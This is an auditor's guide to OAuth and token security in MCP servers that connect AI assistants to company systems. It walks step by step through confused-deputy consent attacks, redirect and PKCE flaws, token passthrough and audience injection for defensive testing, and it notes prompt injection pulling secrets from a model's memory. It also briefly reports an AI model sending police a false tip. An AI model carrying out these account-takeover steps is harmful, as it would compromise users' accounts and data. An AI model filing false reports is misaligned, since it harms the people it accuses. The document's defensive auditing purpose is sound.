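The NSA's sheet is the easiest to turn into audit questions. The NSA recommends an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with versions, patch history and known security problems. It also says that logs should record each tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and that companies with a code audit process should apply its strictest level to MCP servers. The NSA warns that a server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data after users have approved it, without asking them again. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep a dated copy of each server's tool list and compare it with the current one. The sheet dates from May 2026 and cites the November 2025 version of the protocol,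 so auditors should check its statements about sessions and tokens against the July 2026 rules.

OWASP's list, which is still in beta, names risks but doesn't provide tests, so the auditor has to devise them. Five of its ten entries bear directly on the table: exposed or long-lived tokens, permissions that grow over time, weak authentication and authorization, missing audit records, and shadow servers. According to the entry on tokens, secrets can also end up in a model's memory or in debug traces, where a search of files could miss them and an attacker may retrieve them through prompt injection. The other entries mostly concern hostile tools, code and text, which a list of credentials doesn't cover.

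NIST's most specific guidance, IR 8587, covers tokens in general. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed it in September 2026. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidance calls for systems to verify a token's signing key, issuer, audience and validity period. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that tokens should last at most an hour and stay out of logs, and that the guidance is voluntary. The support company's 60-minute access tokens meet the hour limit, but an auditor who checked only token lifetimes would miss that the server has been renewing its database access since set-up.

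The guidance mainly covers tokens with a particular kind of digital signature, so it largely doesn't apply to a static key like the team leader's. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the guidance makes customers responsible for reviewing permissions, while revoking access can take work by both customer and provider. The entry for who can revoke a credential may therefore need a contact at both organizations.

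NIST's work on agents themselves is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies and researchers how to tie an agent's identity to a person's and how to keep its logs safe from tampering. The questions were for a planned project, which left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. In October, Booth (2026) published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it; minimal, temporary and revocable access; and a record of its actions that it can't alter.

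NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, so the company can't always fix a shortfall. But the support company could fix one of its own by recording which employee was behind each database change.

### Choosing a method

Different assumptions need different evidence. For example, the database's settings show that the shared token permits writing, but they don't show whether the MCP server stops a read-only employee from using it to write.

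| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration review | Permissions, lifetimes and registered addresses | Whether the software enforces them |
| Source-code analysis | Whether a check exists, even on rarely used paths | Live settings, and the code of outside services |
| Traffic inspection | The credentials and values that programs really send | How a server would treat a bad request that nobody has sent |
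| Active probing | Whether a server refuses a particular bad request | Requests the auditor didn't think of or couldn't send |
| Conformance tests | Whether a server follows the rules of a standard, one by one | The company's own rules, such as who may edit which customer |
| Log review | What callers did over weeks or months | Events nobody logged, and the people behind a shared credential |

Source-code analysis scales well when the code is available, and Huang and colleagues applied it to 6,137 MCP servers. Philippaerts and colleagues built OAuch, a conformance test for OAuth providers.

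Zhou and colleagues used the Copilot assistant in Visual Studio Code as their MCP client and recorded its traffic with Burp Suite, a program for testing websites. The recording showed whether a login included a PKCE challenge. To find out whether the server required one, they had to remove the challenge and see if the login still worked. A person had to check the consent pages in the browser.

Their tool searched for nine kinds of OAuth flaw and raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 by hand and rejected 54. The errors were concentrated in a few tests. The tool followed at most five redirects, and 43 of the false alarms occurred because it missed checks that a server made later in the chain. In the test for servers that accept an unregistered client identifier, 18 alerts were false and only 12 servers had the flaw. The researchers found one flaw that the tool had missed,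 but they couldn't count any that they had missed too. An auditor should repeat every failed test by hand before reporting it.

An auditor needs access as much as a good method. Of the 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, Zhou and colleagues could fully test only 119. Company access controls blocked them from 316, and another 207 failed to connect or run properly. An internal auditor can ask for accounts on systems that outsiders can't enter.

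For log review, the best source is the service that received the request. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the receiving system's log is independent evidence, while an agent's account of its own actions is only a claim. The log is independent only if the agent can't alter it. The same article gives a reason to keep logs for months. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went unnoticed for 72 days, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have investigated a case like that.

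### Rules for safe testing

Zhou and colleagues were testing other people's live servers, and the limits they set are a good basis for an internal audit.

- Use test accounts and test records. The support company needs at least two test employees with different permissions, a mailbox for each, and a few invented customers.
- Get permission from whoever owns each system. The company can approve tests of its own MCP server, but an outside mailbox provider has its own rules about testing.
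- Send as few requests as will answer the question. Zhou and colleagues replayed authorization codes only in their own sessions, and they didn't overload servers, make destructive changes or keep access afterwards.
- Stop before reaching real data. Once a server has accepted a request that it should refuse, the auditor has found the flaw. Where a full attack would have meant taking over a real account, the researchers stopped at that point and tried the rest only in controlled environments.
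- Record the time of every test and revoke the test tokens at the end, so that colleagues who review the logs don't mistake the audit for an attack.

It can be hard to avoid seeing real data when testing a server that has no login. Zhou and colleagues presumably had to look at some of what the open customer system returned to establish that it held thousands of genuine records. An internal auditor can avoid this by first adding an invented customer and then searching only for that record. If a real record appears anyway, the auditor should stop, note the request, delete the copy and tell the person responsible for the data.

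Testing tools can also be a risk. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run code remotely by sending crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. Auditors should keep such tools up to date and run them on a machine that holds no production credentials.

The auditor should report flaws in the company's own settings to the system's owner, and flaws in somebody else's software privately to its developer, since other companies may be exposed to those too. Zhou and colleagues explained in each report how the flaw worked, how to reproduce it and how to fix it. Nine of the flaws have since received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Other auditors can check their own list of servers against the catalogue.

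## Checking how a client obtains access: registration, consent and code exchange

An employee who clicks "approve" on a consent page assumes that the program named there will receive the access. An attacker can get the access instead by starting a login for their own program and getting the employee to finish it, without stealing a password or forging a token. Whether this works depends mostly on who may register a program with the server and what the employee sees before the server issues a code.

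### One approval, two programs

Many companies that offer an MCP server already run an online service with its own authorization server. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 such authorization servers (4%) let programs register themselves. MCP clients often need automatic registration, so developers build a proxy. The proxy acts as an authorization server for MCP clients and gives each one its own identifier, but it connects to the service behind it as a single ordinary client, using the same identifier whichever program began the login.

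Suppose the support company had connected the mailbox service this way and left registration open. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that would then go as follows:

1. An employee connects the assistant for the first time. The MCP server sends the browser to the mailbox service under its fixed identifier, and the employee approves. The mailbox service stores a cookie in the browser to remember that approval.
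2. The attacker registers their own program with the MCP server and gives a return address on their own site.
3. The attacker sends the employee a login link for that program.
4. The employee clicks it. The MCP server sends the browser to the mailbox service under the same fixed identifier as before. The service finds its cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The mailbox service returns a code to the MCP server, which exchanges it for a mailbox token. The MCP server then issues a code of its own and sends it to the return address that the attacker registered.
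6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and calls the MCP server's tools as the employee.

The usual login checks all pass. The return address matches because the attacker registered it, and PKCE succeeds because the attacker's program started the login. The MCP server is a confused deputy because it uses the employee's approval on behalf of a program the employee has never heard of.

The attack needs four conditions: a fixed identifier at the outside service, automatic registration at the proxy, stored consent at the outside service, and no consent step at the proxy. The support company can't control whether the mailbox service stores consent, and a proxy that serves the public may need open registration, which leaves the last condition to fix. The proxy has to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the browser to the mailbox service. If the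 user hasn't approved the client, the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the code.

To test for this, the auditor registers a second client with a return address on a test site, then opens its login link as a test employee who already uses the assistant. A page that names the second client should appear before the browser reaches the mailbox service. If the employee had never connected the assistant, the mailbox service would show its own consent page, which the auditor could mistake for the proxy's.

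### When the attacker approves the page

A consent page at the proxy isn't enough by itself. Obsidian Security found that an attacker could start the login in their own browser, approve the proxy's consent page, stop when the proxy redirected to the outside service, and send that redirect link to the victim. The victim's browser would go straight to the outside service, which has the victim's earlier approval on record, and the proxy would then deliver its code to the attacker.

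Square's MCP server, which gives access to merchants' payment accounts, was still open to this attack in 2025 even though it had a consent page. Anyone who had previously approved the server could lose control of their account with one click. The attacker could then use the resulting token to read transaction histories and bank account details.

The proxy therefore has to check that the browser returning with a code is the one in which someone approved the consent page. It can set a cookie on approval, tie the login's state value to it, and compare the two when the code arrives. The Model Context Protocol forbids setting the cookie before approval, because a browser that had only opened the page would then have the cookie that is meant to prove approval.

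This cookie doesn't identify a user, so an attacker who can plant their own cookie in the victim's browser passes the check. Obsidian Security showed this on Wix's MCP server by simulating a hijacked Wix subdomain. One weak subdomain would have been enough for the attack, but the test didn't show that Wix had one. Starting the cookie's name with `__Host-` solves the problem, because browsers don't accept such a cookie from another subdomain.

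The test needs two browsers. In the first, the auditor gives approval on the proxy's page and copies the link to the outside service without following it. The auditor then opens the link in the second browser, where a second test employee is logged in. The proxy should reject the code when it comes back.

After a fix, the auditor should repeat the tests with a client that was registered before it. Square restricted the return addresses that new clients could register, but existing clients kept theirs, and the attack still worked through them.

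Libraries can spread the flaw to many servers. FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers, had two advisories within about five months. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes account takeover on servers that stood in front of a login service that lacked automatic registration, such as Microsoft's Entra ID. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes a FastMCP proxy that did not properly check the user's consent when a code came back from GitHub, which skips its own consent page for programs the user has already approved. An auditor should record the library's version but still run the two-browser test, since the first advisory didn't end the problem.

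### Nine flaws in the order of a login

Zhou and colleagues sorted the ways a login can fail into nine types and tested 119 MCP servers for them. The table lists the types in the order they would arise during a login. "Upstream" means the MCP server's own login to a service behind it.

| Step | Missing check | Test, with the auditor's own accounts | Servers affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
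| Registration | Anonymous programs may register any return address | Register a client with an address on an unapproved test site | 114 | Accept only approved addresses or patterns |
| Login link | The client identifier may be one that nobody registered | Replace the identifier with an invented one | 12 | Refuse unknown identifiers |
| Login link | The return address may differ from the registered one | Change the address | 28 | Require an exact match |
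| Login link | PKCE is optional, or the challenge may be unhashed | Remove the challenge, then send an unhashed one | 81 | Refuse both |
| Login link | The state value is missing, fixed or guessable | Compare the values from several logins | 3 | Use a fresh random value and check it on return |
| Consent page | The page hides where the code will go | Read the page in a browser | 72 | Always show the return address |
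| Upstream login | The MCP server leaves out PKCE | Look for a challenge in the upstream link | 12 | Use PKCE there too |
| Upstream login | The MCP server trusts a return address inside the state value | Change that address during a test login | 7 | Keep the address on the server |
| Code exchange | A code works more than once | Redeem the same code twice | 6 | Cancel the code at first use |

The flaw in the first row, found in 114 of the 119 servers, is less alarming than it looks because it is close to what open registration is for. A server that accepts unknown programs will be given unknown addresses. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on a server for error-monitoring data in which the attacker registers an address, sends the victim a link and receives a code only after the victim has logged in and approved. The risk is much higher if the consent page doesn't appear or doesn't show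 where the code will go. At least 67 servers both accept any address and hide it from the user, since 114 do the first and 72 do the second.

Obsidian Security saw some live servers limit registration to local addresses, addresses that open a known desktop program, and approved domains. Restricting who may register is less reliable than restricting these addresses. In Spring's *CVE-2026-22752* (2026), an authorization server required a special token to register a client, but an attacker who held one could register a client with harmful metadata. That metadata could plant a script in the server's pages or make the server send requests to unintended addresses. The auditor should therefore check what the server accepts in every registration field.

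Of the 28 servers that accepted a changed return address, 15 accepted a different domain. The other 13 had weaker forms of the flaw, such as accepting an IP address written as a single decimal number or a path that didn't exist on the registered site. An attacker would usually need a second flaw to exploit a wrong path on the right site. A changed port number isn't a fault when the address is on the user's own computer. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a draft standard, allows this because desktop programs often pick a free port each time.

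The client is normally responsible for the state value, and the researchers used the same client for every server. The three weak values therefore probably came from logins that the MCP servers started themselves.

The consent page should show the address that will receive the code, mainly because an employee who sees an unfamiliar web address there has a chance to stop (the first row of the table). Zhou and colleagues worry about a different case, in which an attacker poses as a desktop program and collects the code at a local port. For that to work, the attacker's program would have to be on the victim's computer, which their threat model assumes is sound. Showing the address would also do little to help, because the genuine program uses a local address too and the employee would see "localhost" either way.

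The counts of upstream login flaws look small partly because only 81 of the 119 servers log in to another service on the user's behalf. Of those 81, 12 (15%) don't use PKCE. Forty of the 81 put routing information inside the state value, and seven of those 40 (18%) fail to protect it.

When the MCP server sends a browser to the service behind it, it must keep track of which client should receive the result. The state flaw arises when developers write that client's return address into the state value, which travels through the browser and normally comes back unchanged. An attacker can begin a login, replace the address inside the state value, and send the link to a victim. After the victim approves, the MCP server reads the altered address and forwards the code there. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw on a server for managing database projects. Obsidian Security found it on a server whose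 upstream service had switched off its consent page for the MCP server, so the victim only had to click the link. The safest fix is to use a random state value and store the return address with it in the server's own records.

### How the detector reached its results

The researchers built their detector as an add-on for the traffic recorder they used, and it worked in four stages.

1. It picked out the OAuth messages and sorted them by return address. An address on the user's computer meant that the MCP client had begun the login, and the address of a remote MCP server meant an upstream login.
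2. It assembled each login from separate messages. The state value connects the login request to the response, and the code connects the response to the exchange.
3. It looked for faults visible in the recording alone, such as an upstream login without PKCE.
4. It sent altered requests, for example with a different return address, and recorded whether the server accepted them.

Without the first two stages, the detector could have attributed a fault to the wrong party. If the upstream login lacks a PKCE challenge, the fault is in the MCP server, which acts as the client there, but if the first login lacks one, the fault may be in the user's program.

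Zhou and colleagues required different evidence for different flaws. Traffic alone was enough to identify a weak state value or a missing upstream challenge. To check PKCE, they combined traffic with altered requests. Five flaws required an altered request followed by a manual check: open registration, unknown identifiers, changed return addresses, tampered state values and reused codes. To check for the hidden return address, a person had to open test links and read the page.

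The detector's precision was 325/379, or 85.75%. Its only known miss was a PKCE fault hidden by an unusual parameter name. The reported recall of 325/326, or 99.69%, is an upper limit because it counts only known misses.

The precision varied so much between tests that the average isn't a good guide to any of them:

| Flaw | Confirmed | False alarms | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
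| Unknown client identifier | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Weak state value | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Changed return address | 28 | 25 | 53% |
| Upstream login without PKCE | 12 | 7 | 63% |
| The other five | 280 | 0 | 100% |

Alerts about a changed return address were correct about half the time. The false ones, and the false alarms about unknown identifiers, all came from the detector's limit of five redirects. The false alarms about state values and upstream PKCE came from unrelated logins in the same recording. An auditor can mostly avoid recording such logins by using a fresh browser profile and closing everything else.

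### An open redirect and a missing PKCE check

One of the tested servers let AI tools create, change and delete documents in a workspace. It accepted a changed return address and didn't insist on PKCE. Zhou and colleagues show how the two flaws could lead to the takeover of an account:

1. The attacker takes an ordinary login link, replaces the return address with one on their own site, and removes the PKCE challenge.
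2. The victim opens the link, logs in at the genuine authorization server and approves.
3. The server doesn't compare the return address with the registered one, so it sends the code to the attacker's site.
4. The attacker presents the code. The server has no challenge on record and asks for no verifier, so it issues a token for the victim's account.

Of the two repairs, only an exact comparison of the return address would break this chain, because the code would then never reach the attacker. Requiring PKCE would not break it. PKCE proves that whoever redeems the code also began the login, and in this attack the same person does both. The attacker writes the link, so they could generate their own verifier, put its hash in the link as the challenge, and present the verifier in the last step.

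The server should still require PKCE, which protects the codes issued when the genuine assistant starts a login. Failure to enforce PKCE is the second most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' counts, after open registration, although they suggest it is the most common. Enforcing it would still have left this account open to takeover.

Exact address matching doesn't stop an attacker who registers their own client on one of the 114 servers that accept any address at registration, because that client's address will match exactly. The login then runs in the name of the attacker's program, and protecting the victim depends on a consent page appearing and showing the right details. A server with open registration therefore needs exact matching, restrictions on registered addresses and a clear consent page, because each covers a different route of attack.

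An auditor should change one thing at a time. If a test link has both a wrong address and no challenge, a refusal doesn't show which check caused it. The auditor can test each check separately by trying one login with a wrong address and a valid challenge, and another with the right address and no challenge.

Both flaws have also appeared in a library that Cloudflare publishes for adding OAuth to MCP servers. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-4143*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the library did not check the return address. An attacker could exploit this if the application using the library automatically approved clients that the user had approved before, as many do. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that an attacker could also make the library skip its PKCE check. Cloudflare fixed both flaws, but a server built on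 an older version would have inherited them even if its developers had made neither mistake.

### What the counts can support

Zhou and colleagues report that 95.8% of the 119 servers they tested accepted any return address at registration. The tested servers were 4.9% of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the survey, and all of them had automatic registration. The figure doesn't apply to the rest, because a server without automatic registration can't have this flaw.

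The study still allows rough limits on the share of affected servers in the larger group. The share is at least 4.7%, because 114 of the 2,428 servers are confirmed cases. It is unlikely to be above 46%, because only 1,118 advertised automatic registration. Duplicates in the larger group make both limits less certain. The study gives no useful upper limit for flaws that don't depend on registration, such as reused codes.

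The sample may also lean towards weaker servers, since the 316 servers blocked by company access controls perhaps had more carefully built logins. This is a guess, because strict network rules can also make developers less careful about everything behind them.

The nine counts sum to 335, but the paper gives a total of 325. The total is more likely to be wrong, because the percentages printed beside the counts agree with the counts (114 of 119 is 95.8%). The paper also uses the total to calculate the detector's precision, which would be 86.1% instead of 85.75% if 335 flaws and 54 false alarms were right. The discrepancy doesn't change any practical conclusion.

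The study shows that these faults exist on live servers and that a small team can find them with ordinary tools, which is enough reason for an auditor to run all nine tests. The company's own results will be more informative than any percentage from the survey.

### Client metadata documents

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated automatic registration in favor of client metadata documents. Under this system, a program's identifier is the URL of a file that its developer publishes. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside matches the URL exactly, and checks that the return address in the login link is one the file lists. According to the MCP proposal that introduced these documents, trust "flows from the client's domain" and no longer from prior registration.

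The old registration method will remain available for some time because the Model Context Protocol requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. In August 2026, a month after the deprecation, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-79786* described open registration in the monitoring program Coroot that accepted any well-formed return address. Before the deprecation, Obsidian Security found support for the replacement on only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers.

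A metadata document proves that somebody controls a web address, but not that they are honest. An attacker can publish one that lists their own site as the return address, with a name and logo of their choosing. Parecki and Smith therefore recommend that the consent page show the hostname of the client identifier, and they allow servers to withhold names and logos that nobody has reviewed. Metadata documents admit unknown programs just as open registration did, so a proxy that accepts them still needs to obtain consent for each client.

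Four other problems deserve a place in the audit:

- The file can change after the employee has approved the program. The developer, or somebody who has broken into their site, can add a return address or swap the encryption keys. The draft leaves it to the server whether to ask the employee again.
- If the developer lets the domain lapse, whoever buys it next takes over the program's identity.
- As Model Context Protocol acknowledges, the documents don't stop one desktop program from posing as another.
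- The authorization server now fetches a web address that a stranger supplies. If it will fetch anything, an attacker can use it to reach systems inside the company's network.

The auditor can easily test for the first problem by publishing a document for a test client, approving the client, and then changing the name and adding a return address in the document. Once the server's stored copy has expired, the auditor logs in with the new address and checks whether the employee would see another consent page. To test for the last problem, the auditor can give the server an identifier that points to a harmless test page on the internal network, then check that page's log for a visit.

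Parecki and Smith require a server that reuses an earlier approval to limit it to the same client and the same service. Otherwise, after an employee lets a program read a calendar, the server could also give that program access to the customer database without the employee's approval.

### The issuer check and what it misses

MCP's other main change concerns the mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server tricks a client into sending it a code issued by an honest server. DeCock (2026), in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, points out that many web applications aren't exposed to this attack because they use only one authorization server, whereas an MCP client may use many.

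The client's defence is to compare the issuer it recorded at the start, meaning the identifier of the authorization server it chose, with a field called `iss` in the response. What it must do depends on whether the field is there and on whether the chosen server's metadata promised to send it, according to Model Context Protocol:

| Metadata promises an issuer | Response contains one | What the client must do |
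|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

The last row leaves a gap that a mix-up attack can exploit. In this attack, the client has chosen the attacker's server, so the attacker writes the metadata and can leave out the promise to send an issuer. If the honest server's response doesn't include an issuer, the client detects nothing wrong and sends the code to the attacker. The check therefore protects the employee only when the honest server sends an issuer, which the July 2026 rules recommend but don't require.

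An auditor who sets up a second authorization server to imitate this attack should not state in its metadata that it sends the issuer. Otherwise the client may reject the response merely because the issuer is missing, and will pass the test while still being vulnerable. The auditor can also check a normal login to see whether the company's own authorization server sends the issuer. IdentityServer, an authorization server made by DeCock's employer, Duende, does so by default, but an administrator can switch this off.

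The gap should narrow. According to Model Context Protocol (MCP), a future version is expected to make clients reject responses without an issuer, and the November 2026 version of Parecki and Smith's draft already requires servers to include one. But MCP's July rules refer to the draft's first version, so a server can comply with MCP and still leave the issuer out.

The client must compare the two identifiers character by character, without ignoring differences in capitalization or a final slash. A typing error in someone's settings may therefore cause a login to fail. A developer in a hurry might be tempted to loosen the comparison, but the error should be fixed in the settings.

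The July version also requires clients to store each identifier and secret with the issuer that provided it, and never to use it with another issuer. Without this rule, a client could send a secret from the company's authorization server to a different one because the MCP server's metadata now pointed there. The support assistant was registered in advance, so the Model Context Protocol recommends that it show an error if the metadata changes this way. The auditor can point a test copy of the MCP server at a second authorization server and check what the assistant sends. Identifiers based on metadata documents are exempt because they are public web addresses that work across authorization servers.

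All these changes concern the program that asks for access. According to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, two hundred agents behind one host would still share one client identity. Tigera sells a product for telling agents apart, but the point is correct. The support company can pass every test of its login and still not know which agent inside the assistant made a given call.

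## Checking shared tokens: where they are accepted and who may pass them on

A sound login controls which program receives a token, but not what that program does with it. The program can pass the token to someone else or present it at a service it wasn't meant for. The operators of any service that then accepts the token know less about the caller than they think.

| Who shares the token | Example | What the receiving service can't tell |
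|---|---|---|
| A person lends a credential to an agent | An employee gives a personal assistant their mailbox password | Whether the employee or the agent acted |
| A server forwards a client's token | The MCP server sends the token it received on to the mailbox service | Which program is really calling, and whether the server checked anything |
| An agent hands its token to another agent | The support assistant gives its token to a reporting agent | Which agent is calling, and whether anyone approved it |

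### Credentials that people lend to agents

A person can lend an AI agent a password in a minute, without anyone's approval. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls sharing credentials this way, including API keys, OAuth tokens and browser session cookies, the "most pressing" security threat to AI agent systems today. Members of the group behind the response report that private equity firms have let assistants log in to email and SharePoint as partners of the firm to research mergers, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

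Lending an agent an employee's credential damages the audit trail and also undermines rate limits and alarms for unusual behavior, which assume that one credential belongs to one person with fairly steady habits. An agent that reads 3,000 messages at night under an employee's name looks much like an intruder. Once staff learn to ignore the alarms it sets off, they may also ignore a real intruder.

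The response is good evidence that lending credentials is common in some regulated industries, but weak evidence that it is the most pressing threat. It comes from a threat-modelling subgroup whose members work with identity systems at technology companies, banks and security vendors, so they are well placed to see the practice. However, they give no counts and don't compare the harm with that of prompt injection, which they list as another threat. People who write identity standards are also likely to notice identity problems first, and the response recommends one of the Foundation's own standards, OpenID Federation. It acknowledges that this standard doesn't address prompt injection.

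The group's main recommendation is to give each agent a separate, traceable identity, which NIST also calls for. An administrator could then see what the agent did and limit it separately. The agent could still obey a hostile email, but the log would show that the agent sent the resulting request.

An auditor can use a test mailbox to check whether the log distinguishes the assistant's actions from a person's. A colleague deletes one message by hand and has the assistant delete another, and the auditor tries to tell the two deletions apart in the log. The support company would fail this test, even though its assistant uses proper OAuth tokens and nobody has lent a password. The fix may be simple, since an access token can carry the identifier of the client that requested it, and the mailbox provider may be able to log that identifier. To find passwords that staff have lent, the auditor needs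 a different search, such as one for employee accounts that log in from a cloud hosting company's addresses.

### Token passthrough

Token passthrough happens when an MCP server accepts a token that was meant for another service and forwards it there. With the mailbox service it would go like this:

1. A client obtains a token for the mailbox service.
2. The client sends that token to the MCP server with a tool call.
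3. The MCP server doesn't check the token's audience. It copies the token into its own request to the mailbox service.
4. The mailbox service finds a valid signature, the right audience and an expiry time in the future, and returns the mail.

Developers have a decent reason to build this, since it takes little code and lets the mailbox service apply the employee's own permissions, which it couldn't do if the server used one shared token for everybody. But the arrangement weakens the checks on either side of it.

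The MCP server may be unable to read a token that another system issued, so it can't tell its clients apart. The mailbox service's log may attribute the request to the program that first obtained the token, even though the MCP server sent it. An investigator would then have two logs, neither of which shows the whole path. If the MCP server allows each employee 20 searches a minute, a client that holds the mailbox token can easily avoid that limit by calling the mailbox service directly, where only that service's own limit applies. A thief with a stolen mailbox token can also copy data out through the MCP server. Model Context Protocol gives these as reasons for its rule that a server must not accept any token that wasn't explicitly issued for it. It adds that a server which only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and that these are easier to add if the server has had its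 own tokens from the start.

An MCP server can also follow the rule about accepting tokens but break the rule against forwarding them. For example, it receives a token meant for it, checks it properly, and then sends it on to the mailbox service. The mailbox service should refuse the token because the audience is wrong. If the request works, either the mailbox service isn't checking audiences or the token's audience covers both the MCP server and the mailbox service.

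### How audience values limit a token

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, defines the `resource` field in the assistant's login request. The authorization server should respond with a token whose audience field, `aud`, contains only the MCP server. If the mailbox service checks audiences too, it will reject a forwarded token.

This arrangement can fail unnoticed in three ways. First, the authorization server may ignore the request and issue a token that works everywhere. The standard doesn't require the server to confirm which service the token is for, according to IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), a draft meant to fill that gap. Second, the company may have given all its services the same audience value, such as "internal", so each service can check the audience correctly and still accept tokens meant for the others. Third, the token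 may list several audiences. A service may accept a token if it recognises any one of them, so a token that lists both the MCP server and the mailbox service would pass the check at both.

The auditor should therefore start by reading a token. Many access tokens are signed text that anyone holding them can decode. For the rest, the authorization server may offer an address where a service can look up their contents. The `aud` field of the assistant's token should identify only the MCP server.

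The next test, from the audit plan, looks up a test customer with a payroll token, which the MCP server should refuse with status 401. The token should come from the same authorization server, still work at the payroll system and, if the authorization server will issue such a token, carry the scope that the MCP server looks for. Otherwise the MCP server may refuse the token for its age or scope, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the server checks the token's audience. Trying one tool that reads and one that edits can show whether the developers put the check in only some of the tools. The auditor should then run the same test in the other direction, sending the assistant's MCP token straight to the mailbox service and to the database.

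To find passthrough, the auditor compares the token that arrives at the MCP server with the one that leaves it. In a test environment, a recording proxy on each side of the server can capture both. The auditor makes the same harmless call from two test employees' accounts and searches all of each outgoing request for the incoming token, since a server can also put a token in the URL or message body. The auditor needs to record only a hash of each token, which shows whether two tokens match without leaving usable credentials in the audit notes.

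| Token leaving the MCP server | What it means |
|---|---|
| The same one that arrived | Token passthrough |
| A new one, identical for both employees | One stored credential serves everybody |
| A new one for each employee, with no mention of the server | The outside service can't distinguish the server from the employee |
| A new one that identifies both the employee and the server | The outside service can check and log both |

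At the support company, the mailbox connection should give a different token for each employee. The database connection will give the same token for both employees, which isn't passthrough but has its own risks.

### Audience injection

The audience check works only if the token contains the right audience value. In 2024 Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele of the University of Stuttgart found a way for an attacker to choose that value. The attack, called audience injection, targets client assertions, not access tokens. A client assertion is a short signed message that a client uses instead of a password to prove its identity to an authorization server. It names an audience so that a server that receives the assertion can't use it at another server.

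Würtele and colleagues describe the attack on a client that deals with two authorization servers, one honest and one run by the attacker, and signs with the same key for both:

1. The attacker's server publishes metadata that gives the honest server's token address as its own.
2. The client registers with the attacker's server, which assigns it the same identifier that it has at the honest one. Client identifiers aren't secret.
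3. The client has to prove its identity to the attacker's server at some other address, such as the one for revoking tokens. It signs an assertion and, as several standards allowed, uses the token address from the metadata as the audience.
4. The attacker receives an assertion whose audience is the honest server, and presents it there.

The honest server finds a valid signature and its own address in the audience field, so it treats the attacker as the client and lets them obtain tokens in the client's name. Sender-constrained tokens don't prevent this, because the attacker is posing as the client from the start and can register their own key. The attack doesn't work when the client sends its request to the token address, because that request goes to the honest server and the attacker never sees it.

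The honest server can't fix this, because nothing in the assertion is wrong. The client has to stop copying the audience from a field that an untrusted party filled in. Jones (2026), in *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability*, describes three repairs the standards' editors considered. The client could use the exact address to which it sends the assertion as the audience, but then one server would have many identifiers, and two servers might share an address. Adding a new field would have meant changing all the affected software. The editors chose the server's issuer identifier as the only permitted audience, and the client must check that identifier when it fetches the metadata.

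The researchers reported the flaw in September 2024. Some software libraries had the fix by December, and the public learned of the flaw in February 2025. The corrected OAuth standard didn't reach its final editing stage until May 2026, so an auditor who relies on an older published standard could approve a vulnerable client.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27370* rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.9 out of 10. The attack is hard to carry out in open banking, where, as Jones notes, the attacker would have to register a bank or take one over. It is easier against an agent that connects to any MCP server a user chooses, because whoever runs the MCP server also chooses which authorization server it points to. Most desktop agents aren't exposed because they have no signing key. A hosted agent platform that signs its assertions could be exposed, and client metadata documents would make the attack easier,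 because a program that uses one has the same identifier everywhere and every server reads its keys from the same file. Würtele and colleagues accept separate keys for each server as a fallback, but that wouldn't help if all the keys were in that file, since each server would accept any of them.

To test a client that signs assertions, the auditor sets up an authorization server whose metadata gives the token address of a second test server, then has the client revoke a token at the first server. The assertion the first server receives should have that server's issuer identifier as its only audience. The auditor does not need to present the assertion to the second server.

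### Exchanging a token instead of forwarding it

A server that may not forward the employee's token still needs some way to show the next service whom it is working for. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define one. The server sends the token it received to an authorization server and gets a new token for the next service in return. The support company's MCP server would send these fields to replace its shared database token:

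| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `subject_token` | The employee's token for the MCP server |
| `actor_token` | A token that identifies the MCP server |
| `resource` | The database's address |
| `scope` | Reading customer records |

If the authorization server agrees, the new token would contain something like this:

```
{
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "customers.read",
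  "act": { "sub": "mcp-server" }
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the person the request is made for, and the actor, `act`, is the program making it. The standard calls this delegation. If the MCP server leaves out the actor token, it can get at best an impersonation token, which identifies only the employee, so the database can't tell that a program was involved. Both stop passthrough, but only delegation lets the database log both the employee and the program. The database could also refuse changes from an employee with read-only access, which it currently relies on the MCP server to do.

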